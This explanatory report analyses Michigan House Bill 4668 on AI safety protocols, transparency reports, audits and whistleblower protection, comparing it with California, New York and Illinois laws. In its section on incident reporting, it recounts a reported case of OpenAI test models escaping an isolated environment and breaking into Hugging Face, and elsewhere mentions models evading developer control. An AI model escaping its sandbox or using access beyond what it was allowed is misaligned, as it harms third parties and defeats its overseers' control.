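# Michigan House Bill 4668: the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act

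## Which developers and which harms the bill covers

Michigan House Bill 4668, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act, is a proposed state law on catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence. It would require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a plan for preventing such harm, report on it at least every 90 days, and pay an outside firm to check each year whether they followed it. Rep. Sarah Lightner, a Republican from Springport, introduced the bill on June 24, 2025, and it went first to the House Judiciary Committee, which she chaired. It has not become law. The latest action listed on LegiList's *HB 4668* page is a referral to the House Committee on Communications and Technology on March 19, 2026. *Michigan House closes out key bill-passing window* (Begay and Jackson, 2026) reported on December 4 that the House's chance to advance its own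 bills had effectively ended that week.

The bill is about foundation models, the general-purpose systems underneath products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One such model can draft contracts, write software and answer chemistry questions. Section 3 of the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. This excludes chess engines and programs that only look for tumors in scans. The definition has no minimum size, so it includes a hobbyist's small language model. The bill therefore needs another criterion to identify the few companies whose models might do harm on a large scale.

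The bill uses the cost of computing to determine which developers it covers. To train a model, a developer runs examples through it and repeatedly adjusts its numerical parameters, using thousands of specialized chips. More computing has generally produced more capable models, so legislators use its cost as a proxy for capability. Capability is hard to write into a statute because nobody knows for sure what a model can do until after training, testers disagree about how to measure it, and the tests go out of date quickly. A developer can estimate its computing costs in advance, and an accountant can check them afterwards. The proxy is rough because training methods improve, so the same spending produces a more capable model each year. A developer can also train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and keep much of the large model's ability.

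### The two tests for a large developer

A "large developer" has to meet two tests, and it has to meet both:

- It has developed a foundation model with computing worth at least $5 million.
- Within the preceding 12 months, it has developed one or more foundation models with computing worth at least $100 million in total.

Both amounts depend on US cloud-computing prices at the time the developer used the computing, not on what the developer paid. A company that owns its chips therefore can't get below either threshold by citing low internal costs. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running continuously for about twelve weeks. The same chips would use up $5 million in about four days.

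Under the bill, a large developer must meet "both" spending tests, but some press accounts suggested that either was enough. MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, from a Lansing news service, defined large developers as those spending more than $100 million a year on foundation models "or $5 million on one particular model". Gander Newsroom wrote of companies above the $100 million mark "and those" above the $5 million mark, which most readers would take the same way. On that reading, a startup with one $5 million model would have the same obligations as the biggest companies. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a nonpartisan staff analysis for House members, describes the requirement correctly.

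Four hypothetical developers illustrate how the two tests work together. One finished a single $120 million model this year. That model meets both tests, so the bill covers the developer.

Another developer trained thirty models at $4 million each. It also spent $120 million, but it is not a large developer because none of its models reached $5 million. However, the $5 million test has no time limit. If the company also made a $6 million model three years ago, that model satisfies the $5 million test, this year's thirty satisfy the $100 million test, and the company is a large developer.

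A developer with one $60 million model and nothing else passes the $5 million test comfortably and fails the other, so it is outside.

A company that trained a $300 million model but finished it 14 months ago and has built nothing since is no longer a large developer, even if millions of people still use the model. This is odd for a bill about catastrophes, since the danger from a widely used model doesn't end after a year. In practice, the leading companies release new models far more often than once a year, so the gap matters mostly for a firm that falls behind or stops training models. There is a similar gap for newcomers. The definition covers a company that "has developed" a model, so on a plain reading, a newcomer could spend $300 million on its first model and have no duties under the bill until the model existed.

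### What the developer tests leave open

The hardest question is which computing counts. The tests concern a model developed "with a quantity of computing power" and do not include the word "training". Companies also use a great deal of computing to run finished models for customers. The natural reading excludes this use, because serving customers is not developing a model. But the boundary is blurry, because running a model is now partly how developers build the next one. They have models produce large numbers of practice answers, grade the answers and train on the results.

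The bill is equally unclear about whether failed training runs count toward a model's cost. Suppose a company spends $50 million on a run that fails and $60 million on the one that works. The company is a large developer if both runs count, for a total of $110 million, but not if only the successful run does. The bill also has no rule for adding up the computing of affiliated companies, which leaves some room to avoid coverage by spreading models among subsidiaries.

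The definition also does not require a developer to have any link to Michigan. The Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach*, a critical commentary, describes the bill as applying to "AI developers in Michigan", but the text would cover a company in San Francisco or Beijing as well as one in Detroit. A court would presumably require some connection to the state, such as customers there, before letting Michigan enforce the law against a developer based elsewhere. Reading the bill as limited to developers based in Michigan would solve that problem, but the bill would then probably cover very few companies, if any.

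The bill does not exempt universities. For now this is mostly theoretical, because a university would have to spend $100 million on computing for foundation models within a year to be covered.

### What counts as a critical risk

A large developer must plan for, test for and report on "critical risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that its development, storage or deployment of a foundation model will lead to a disaster of a certain size and kind. Including storage makes sense because a thief can take a model that its developer never released.

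On size, the disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". Either is enough. On kind, it must come about through one of these incidents:

- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack that a foundation model carries out or assists;
- conduct by a foundation model, with limited human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it, provided the crime is one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or aiding a crime counts as well.

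A court would have some trouble applying the clause about crimes, because crimes of intent depend on a person's state of mind and the law has no settled way of attributing one to software. The bill addresses this by treating the model's actions as if an individual had taken them. That helps, but it doesn't settle how much intent to attribute to the imagined individual. The clause also excludes many accidents. If a model's error kills 200 people, the clause covers it only if a person acting the same way would have been at least grossly negligent.

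The bill has a separate rule for harm that an "intervening individual" inflicts, such as someone who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help. Such harm counts only if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely for that individual to inflict it. The definition covers the risk if the chatbot corrects, one by one, the mistakes that would have defeated an amateur, but probably not if it only repeats what is in a library textbook. The bill doesn't specify a baseline for this test, and help that is substantial compared with a search engine may be trivial compared with a rival company's model. The bill clumsily lists this rule as a fourth kind of incident, though it adds no new kind of disaster to the other three.

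The bill's threshold is $1 billion, though some sources give other figures. The bill's text has $1,000,000,000.00, and the Michigan Legislature's official PDF has the same number. The House Fiscal Agency gives $1.0 million, which is probably a conversion error. Its analysis expresses other large sums in millions, so the correct entry would have been $1,000.0 million. *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025) and Gander Newsroom both give $100 million.

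The error affects which risks count as critical. Suppose a model helps to carry out a cyberattack that costs its victims $400 million. This is the right kind of incident, but the damage is below the $1 billion threshold, so the risk of such an attack is not a critical risk unless the attack also kills or seriously injures more than 100 people, as one on hospitals or a power grid might. Under either of the wrong figures, it would count. Even under the correct figure, the definition depends on what is foreseeable, and after such an attack the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a billion-dollar one.

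One example is a fraud in which a model, acting mostly on its own, sets up fake companies and takes $2 billion from investors. A foreseeable and material risk of this is a critical risk because fraud is a crime of intent, human intervention is limited, and the loss is twice the threshold. If a gang plans and runs the same fraud and uses the model only to write its emails, the loss falls outside the definition, because human intervention is no longer limited and no weapon or cyberattack is involved.

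The bill also has no rule for adding incidents together, which matters when an autonomous fraud has many victims. Taking $2 billion from one bank would clearly be one incident, but taking the same sum from 400,000 pensioners, at $5,000 each, could count as one incident or 400,000.

### Similar wording in New York and Illinois

Much of this language also appears in bills from other states. The closest match is Illinois House Bill 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*. The two bills' definitions of an AI model and their harm thresholds are nearly identical, and both require developers to report every 90 days on a period running from 120 to 30 days before publication. Such specific overlap makes a common template likely, but neither bill credits the other. Michigan's bill also resembles New York's RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict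 Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) called a later version of the New York bill "similar legislation", and *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* found "many similarities". Neither article claimed that Michigan's bill was derived from New York's.

Illinois's bill sets a lower bar for risk, "non-trivial" where Michigan's has "material", and it also covers disasters that result from a model evading the control of its developer or user. Michigan's bill mentions loss of control only among the possibilities that a developer's testing must take into account. Damage from a model that evaded control would count as critical under Michigan's bill only if it also came through a weapon, a cyberattack or crime-like conduct. Illinois's test for developers is also simpler, applying to anyone who has trained at least one foundation model with $100 million of computing.

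The RAISE Act as introduced, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, also uses the $5 million and $100 million figures, but applies them only to "frontier models". These are models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million, plus any models distilled from them. Anyone who trains an original frontier model has therefore already passed both figures, so the $5 million test matters only for distilled models. Under Michigan's bill, by contrast, the costs of a developer's mid-sized models all count toward the $100 million.

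New York's bill also avoided several gaps in Michigan's. It counted only computing used in training, exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research, and required a developer to have a safety plan before training the model that would make it a large developer. An amended version from the New York State Senate limited the act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. However, the introduced bill covered fewer harms than Michigan's. It did not list cyberattacks separately, so an attack that a person directed with a model's help would not count.

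The table shows how all three bills apply to the four developers and to a fifth developer with two $60 million models. It assumes that every model costing over $100 million took more than 10^26 operations, that none of the models is distilled, and that the developers built nothing earlier.

| Developer | Michigan HB 4668 | RAISE Act as introduced | Illinois HB 3506 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $120 million model, this year | Covered | Covered | Covered |
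| Thirty $4 million models, this year | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| One $60 million model, this year | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| One $300 million model, 14 months ago | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Two $60 million models, this year | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The tests in laws now on the books

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 bases its thresholds on computing operations and revenue rather than spending on computing. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties, including publishing a safety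 framework, apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as enacted, uses the same revenue threshold.

A revenue test changes which developers are covered. A startup that spends $120 million of its investors' money on a model and has hardly any sales would be a large developer in Michigan, but would owe only the lighter duties in California. Michigan's bill would no longer cover the company with the 14-month-old model, but SB 53 has no 12-month window on training, so the company would remain under California's heavier duties for as long as its revenue stays high enough.

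Falling computing prices also affect the two thresholds differently. If the price of computing halves, a developer can use twice as many operations to train a model before reaching the Michigan bill's $100 million threshold. California's threshold stays at 10^26 operations, so more developers reach it as computing gets cheaper, and the state then relies on its revenue test to spare small developers the heavier duties.

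## What developers would have to write, publish and report

A large developer's main duty under House Bill 4668 would be to write and follow a safety and security protocol, a document describing how it manages critical risks. Leading AI companies already publish versions of this document voluntarily, and the bill would make the practice a legal duty. Anthropic released its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy's if-then commitments, the company would have to bring in stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to help someone make a dangerous weapon. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

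### The twelve parts of a protocol

Section 5 of the bill lists twelve things that a protocol must describe in detail, "as applicable". The developer would have to explain how it decides which models pose too little critical risk to be covered. It would also have to set thresholds for intolerable risk, give "any justification" for them, and explain what it will do if a model crosses one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has such a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

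Two of the protocol's twelve parts cover testing. The developer would describe how it tests for critical risks and how the tests account for the possibility that the model evades control, or that people misuse it, modify it, run it with more computing power or use it to create another model. A model that looks harmless in a short test can be much more capable with more computing power, or after someone retrains it to ignore its safeguards. The protocol would also explain how the developer decides whether to test again after it changes a model, gives more people access or combines it with other software. For example, a chatbot that can only describe a chemical reaction might be able to carry it out once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

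The developer would also have to explain how it uses the results to decide whether to deploy a risky model, which safeguards it uses, and how it judges their effectiveness and limits. It would have to describe its physical, digital and organizational security against outside thieves and its own staff. It would also need a plan for when a critical risk occurs or is about to occur.

In the protocol, the developer would also state when and to whom it will report an incident, and under what conditions it will revise the protocol. It would identify the parts it believes are detailed enough for independent scientists to assess its methods, and name the experts who can see unredacted versions. It would also describe any other role for a third party with no financial interest in the outcome. This part of the bill does not require such a role, so a developer that uses no outside reviewers could presumably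 say so.

### Promises that the developer chooses

These requirements do not set a minimum level of safety. A developer could choose a reckless threshold, such as releasing any model unless tests show that it can design a working nerve agent without human help. An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act banned deployment that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final law does not. California's SB 53 also "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

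Section 7 of the bill would require a large developer to "produce, implement, follow, and conspicuously publish" its protocol. A company that promised to test every new model for hacking ability and then skipped a test would break the law, even if the model turned out to be harmless. This would give a cautious company's promises some legal force, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less, since they can only break commitments they have made.

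The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53, which also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. The accusation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards its framework required at that risk level. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

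Much the same argument would apply under Michigan's bill. A vaguely written protocol would make it easier for a developer to defend itself, although the yearly auditor would have to identify passages too unclear to check.

Even if the bill were drafted more clearly, tests may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found its own preset levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. It supported a lengthy laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. An attorney general will struggle to prove in court that a model has crossed a threshold if its developer can't tell.

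### The transparency report

At least once every 90 days, a large developer would also publish a transparency report containing:

- the conclusions of any risk assessments it made under its protocol during the reporting period;
- for each type of critical risk, an assessment of what its most dangerous model could do, if this differs from the previous period;
- if it deployed or modified a model that is more dangerous than any it already had deployed, its reasons for deploying the model, how it made the decision and what safeguards it put in place.

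For the last two items, the developer would compare models as if it had deployed them without adequate safeguards. The capability assessment covers models "whether deployed or not". Suppose a company's public chatbot is its best model at chemistry, but an unreleased model is much better at hacking. The company would assess the chatbot for weapons risks and the unreleased model for cyberattack risks. Readers would learn roughly how dangerous the company's unreleased technology was, although the bill does not require the company to name the model.

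The bill also defines deployment broadly, to include a company's own use of a model, except use that is reasonably necessary to develop that model or to evaluate models. A company that used an unreleased model in its payroll department would have deployed it, and would have to give an explanation if the model was more dangerous than those already in use. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a model is deployed only when a developer makes it available to a third party.

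Each report would be at least 30 days out of date when published, because it covers the period from 120 days to 30 days before publication. The 30 days give the company time to write and check the report. A report published on July 1 would cover about March 3 to June 1. If the company then waited the full 90 days, its next report would come out on September 29 and cover June 1 to August 30, leaving no gap. But if the company released a model on June 2, the public might wait 119 days for its reasons, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

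### Records, redactions and false statements

Developers would have to keep records of their risk tests and results for five years, in enough detail for qualified outsiders to repeat the tests. For a test of hacking ability, that would probably mean keeping the exact tasks, the instructions and software tools given to the model, the number of attempts and the grading rules. The bill does not clearly require developers to keep the model itself, and nobody could repeat the test without it.

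The developer would have to publish its documents on a conspicuous page of its website, but it could redact them as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It would have to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for at least five years. The attorney general could inspect that version on request, including any thresholds redacted as trade secrets. The inspection provision applies to redacted documents and does not mention the underlying test records.

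SB 53 also requires developers to keep unredacted material for five years, but its redaction clause doesn't give the attorney general a right to inspect it, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

Michigan's bill would also ban knowingly false or materially misleading statements and omissions "in or regarding" the required documents. This would cover an executive who lied about the protocol in an interview, but not a careless mistake, because the developer has to know that the statement is false or misleading. California's rule is stricter on this point. It does not require knowledge, but it excuses statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith.

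### Weakening a protocol just before a release

The bill's publication deadline would let a developer change its safety protocol and release a model before disclosing the change. Suppose a developer's protocol requires a month of outside testing before any release. On June 1 the company deletes that requirement, and on June 2 it releases a risky model that no outsider has tested. It has until July 1 to publish the change. Its July transparency report would include the conclusions of any risk assessments from May, but the company could wait until September 29 to give its reasons for the release. The publication rules would not prevent this, and the bill does not require the company to explain why it changed the protocol.

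The old protocol could provide some protection, because it has to state the conditions for revising it. If it required a board vote or two weeks' notice, a company that skipped that step would have failed to follow its protocol. But the company writes those conditions and could let itself make changes whenever it sees fit. The ban on false statements would cover a spokesperson who told customers in mid-June that the published protocol was still in force, knowing that it wasn't, but the company could avoid violating the ban by saying nothing.

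Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is a real example of a company withdrawing a major promise, though it did so far more openly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explained that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, effective February 24, moved the most ambitious safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

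Anthropic has dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, as Semafor reported, but its document still commits it to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, but it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, but its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Both conditions would be hard to establish. Anthropic (2026) later clarified on its policy updates page that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though it does not promise to do so.

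If the policy had been Anthropic's protocol under HB 4668, the change would have been legal. Breaking the pause commitment would have violated the bill on February 23 but not on February 24. Anthropic published the new version and its reasons on the day it took effect, but the bill would have let the company wait until March 26 and give no reasons. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it commits the company to publishing any new version on or before its effective date. Adding the same rule to the bill would close much of the gap.

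An earlier change resembles the hypothetical more closely. In May 2025, Anthropic removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its more dangerous models. It began applying that tier of safeguards the same month. It said models at that level did not warrant such protection.

In a post shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic explained that it would keep a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The pause commitment was in the voluntary policy, so dropping it did not by itself change what California could enforce. Michigan's attorney general might argue that both documents belong to the protocol, since the bill defines it as the procedures a developer uses to manage critical risks. The company would reply that only the document it wrote to meet section 5 counts. The bill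 doesn't settle this, and a developer could use the same arrangement to keep the attorney general from enforcing its most demanding promises.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

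### Publication and incident reports in California and New York

California and New York require the same frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster noted in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both laws also require things that Michigan's bill does not, such as a yearly review of the framework and an account of how the developer uses national and international standards. The table compares the main deadlines. SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the final RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

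| | Michigan HB 4668 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public account of a new model's risks | Up to 119 days after release, with reasons for release only if the model is more dangerous than those already deployed | By the time of release | By the time of release |
| Risks from unreleased models | Public capability assessment when the picture changes | Confidential summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months | Confidential summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months |
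| Changes to the safety plan | Published within 30 days | Published within 30 days, with a justification | Published within 30 days, with a justification |
| Critical safety incidents | The developer's protocol decides when and whom to tell | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours |

California and New York also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. Michigan's bill sets no deadline and names no state office to receive reports. A developer that promised to tell the state about every serious security failure within a day would have to do so, but it could instead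 promise to report only incidents that kill someone.

Fixed deadlines help only if the law covers the incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED explained that SB 53 did not require a report because the law covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and its provision on deceptive models excludes tests designed to elicit deception. New York's final law defines incidents the same way, so its shorter deadline would not have helped. The earlier version of New York's law would probably have covered the break-in, because it counted a model acting on its own without a user's request as an incident if this was evidence of increased risk.

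In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors.

Under HB 4668, OpenAI's own protocol would have determined whether it had to report the break-in. The capability assessment could still have revealed something about the danger. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters for the test, and the bill would require developers to assess their most dangerous models on roughly the assumption that such filters are off. If the unreleased model was OpenAI's most capable at cyberattacks, OpenAI would have had to assess that ability in a later transparency report, but the report would not necessarily have mentioned the escape.

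## Outside audits, whistleblower protection and enforcement

Because developers would write their own protocols and report on their own conduct, House Bill 4668 would also rely on outside auditors, employees and the attorney general to hold developers accountable.

### What the auditor would check

Section 9 would require a large developer to retain "a reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year. The auditor's report would answer three questions:

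- Did the developer follow its safety and security protocol, and if not, where did it fall short?
- Which parts of the protocol were too unclear for the auditor to tell?
- Does the auditor believe that the developer knowingly made false or misleading statements, or broke the rules on where to publish documents and how to redact them?

The last question covers only subsections 2 to 4 of section 7, so it leaves out the duties in subsection 1 to publish transparency reports and keep test records. An auditor would not have to mention that a developer had skipped reports, unless the developer had committed to them in its protocol. Anyone could notice that a report was missing from a website, but outsiders can't check whether a developer has kept its test records. The House Fiscal Agency describes the audit as covering all of the transparency requirements, which is broader than the bill's text.

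The developer would have to give the auditor everything it produced to comply with the act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. If the developer had promised in its protocol to test every model for hacking ability, the auditor could ask for the test logs and the internal messages approving each release.

The developer would have to publish the report within 90 days of its completion, but the bill doesn't set a deadline for completing it or specify what period it must cover. If the auditor started in January and finished on October 1, the public might not learn until December 30 that the developer had broken a promise the year before.

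The auditor could redact the report on the same grounds that a developer can redact its own documents, but would have to keep the original for the attorney general to inspect. The developer could probably redact it too, because the bill lets it redact any document it publishes under the act. A company that blacked out an embarrassing finding as a trade secret would risk the attorney general asking for the original.

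### Following a plan and having a good one

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its safety framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. Michigan's bill requires only a compliance review.

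If a protocol used the nerve-agent threshold described earlier, the auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests and acted on the results. A developer that did both would pass, even if the auditor thought the threshold was reckless. The auditor could include that opinion in the report, but the developer would have no duty to ask for it.

A compliance audit can still change how a company behaves. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. This evidence comes from other industries, so it is only suggestive for AI companies.

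Vague promises are a bigger obstacle, because almost any behavior can satisfy them and the audit becomes a formality. The bill requires the auditor to list every passage that was too unclear to check. An auditor of OpenAI's framework would probably have had to list the ambiguous passage behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The bill does not require a developer to rewrite these passages. However, section 5 requires a protocol to describe its contents "in detail", and an attorney general could use a long list of unclear passages to argue that it doesn't.

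### Whether qualified and independent auditors exist

The bill does not define "reputable" or require auditors to have a license, and the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. The bill also does not expressly stop the auditor from owning shares in the developer or selling it other services. The only specific qualification is that the auditor would have to employ or contract with at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models.

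Few firms are strong in both compliance reviews and AI. Homewood and colleagues rated the Big Four accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews and low on AI expertise. They gave the opposite ratings to evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. They suggest that an accounting firm and an evaluation firm could work together, but the bill would also accept an accounting firm that hired one safety expert on contract. One person would struggle to check a leading company's work on the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and model theft.

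There were few such experts at the end of 2025. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that organizations specializing in safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 employees and METR between 21 and 50. They concluded that these organizations could not immediately give every leading developer the most thorough kind of audit, but could probably provide broad coverage at lower levels. Some of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organizations, which would gain customers from mandatory audits, so the claim about broad coverage deserves some caution. Still, Michigan's bill would cover only a few companies and require a fairly narrow audit of each.

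A lack of independence among auditors is harder to fix than a shortage of them. In other industries, a common rule of thumb is that an auditor's independence is at risk if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An audit firm whose only clients were five AI developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each. Developers also control access to their unreleased models, so they may refuse further access to an evaluator that embarrasses them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay auditors instead, though they acknowledge there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work.

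The bill would make this conflict of interest worse in one respect. Each broken promise that an audit report identifies could bring a fine of up to $1 million, so the developer would be paying someone to collect evidence against it. A careless or overly friendly auditor would risk little under the bill, because its fines apply only to developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend a separate body that could inspect auditors' work and take away their accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, but the bill does not create one.

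### Audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of leading AI developers when Gov. JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028. New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but that provision was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

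The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, has several protections that Michigan's bill lacks. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. The audit report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, compared with 90 in Michigan. Illinois developers still choose and pay their auditors.

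The Illinois audit also covers more of the law, including the duty to publish transparency reports. But the Illinois auditor only has to determine whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe "material" deviations, whereas Michigan's auditor would report any instance in which the developer failed to follow its protocol. Illinois also doesn't require a list of unclear passages, as Michigan would. Neither state would make the auditor judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate.

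Illinois also lets developers restrict how auditors handle sensitive material, for example by making them read it on the premises or banning them from taking notes. Homewood and colleagues illustrate the risk of misuse with the case of an Amazon Web Services insider who discovered a security weakness during a compliance review and later used it to get into Capital One's stored data. Michigan's bill has no such provision, so a developer would have to negotiate restrictions with its auditor, and they could disagree about whether the restrictions were compatible with the access the bill guarantees.

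Some of the same companies have since promised audits voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's internal safety controls are working. This goes further than the Michigan audit, which checks whether a company follows its procedures, because a company can follow them perfectly and still have controls that fail.

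The accord creates no legal duties, though, and the auditor would report to a committee of the company's board. The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Michigan's bill also sets no such deadline, but it would let the attorney general sue a company that never hired an auditor or never published the report.

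### Protection for employees who report a danger

Employees may know about problems that a company does not show its auditor. Section 11 would bar a large developer from firing, threatening or otherwise discriminating against an employee for telling an "appropriate federal or state authority" that the developer's activities pose a critical risk. The protection would also apply if the employee was about to make a report, or if someone else made one on the employee's behalf.

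The bill defines "employee" broadly to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisors who work on critical risks. An unpaid biologist who advises a company on weapons tests would therefore have the same protection as its staff.

The range of protected reports is narrower. An employee who makes a false report loses protection only if they know it is false. But the information has to indicate a critical risk, so a warning about a danger to 60 people would not qualify unless it also involved more than $1 billion in damage. Section 11 also covers only reports to a government authority, so it would not protect an engineer fired for speaking to a journalist, a manager or the yearly auditor. This could make the audits less useful, because employees who fear retaliation may keep quiet when the auditor interviews them.

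Developers would also have to give employees an internal channel for reporting critical risks anonymously. The developer would update the employee monthly on its investigation, so it would need something like a website where the employee could log in anonymously with a case number. It would keep the reports and updates for at least seven years and share them every quarter with the officers and directors who had no conflict of interest.

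An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for damages, legal costs, back pay and reinstatement, but would have only 90 days to do so. Someone fired on March 1 would have until May 30 to find a lawyer, decide whether to sue one of the world's richest companies, and file the suit.

The employee would also have to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that he or she was about to make a protected report. According to the House Fiscal Agency, this means persuading the judge or jury that the claim is highly probable. Most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not. If a company fired an engineer the day before a planned call to the attorney general's office, a written appointment and a draft statement might be enough evidence, but a remark to a colleague about "telling someone" probably wouldn't be. Read literally, the rule applies even to employees who have already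 reported, but a court would probably limit it to those who had not, because it makes little sense otherwise.

A developer that violated section 11 would also face a civil fine of up to $500. Damages for retaliation could be much larger, particularly for a well-paid researcher, and so would be a stronger deterrent than the fine. The fine matters more for the internal channel, because an employee can sue only over retaliation and the attorney general's power to seek million-dollar fines does not extend to section 11. A company that never set up the channel would therefore risk little more than the $500.

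### What the bill adds to Michigan's existing whistleblower law

Most of these limits come from *The Whistleblowers' Protection Act* (Michigan Legislature, 1980), which has the same 90-day limit, burden of proof and $500 maximum fine. The bill would leave that law in place and add to it.

The existing act protects employees who report a violation or suspected violation of the law to a public body, but not those who report a danger that is legal, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Section 11 would protect an engineer who warned the state that a new model could help amateurs make a pathogen, even if releasing the model broke no law.

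The bill would make it illegal for a developer to ignore its own protocol, so an employee who told the attorney general about a skipped test would be reporting a violation of state law. The 1980 act would protect that employee even if the skipped test created no critical risk.

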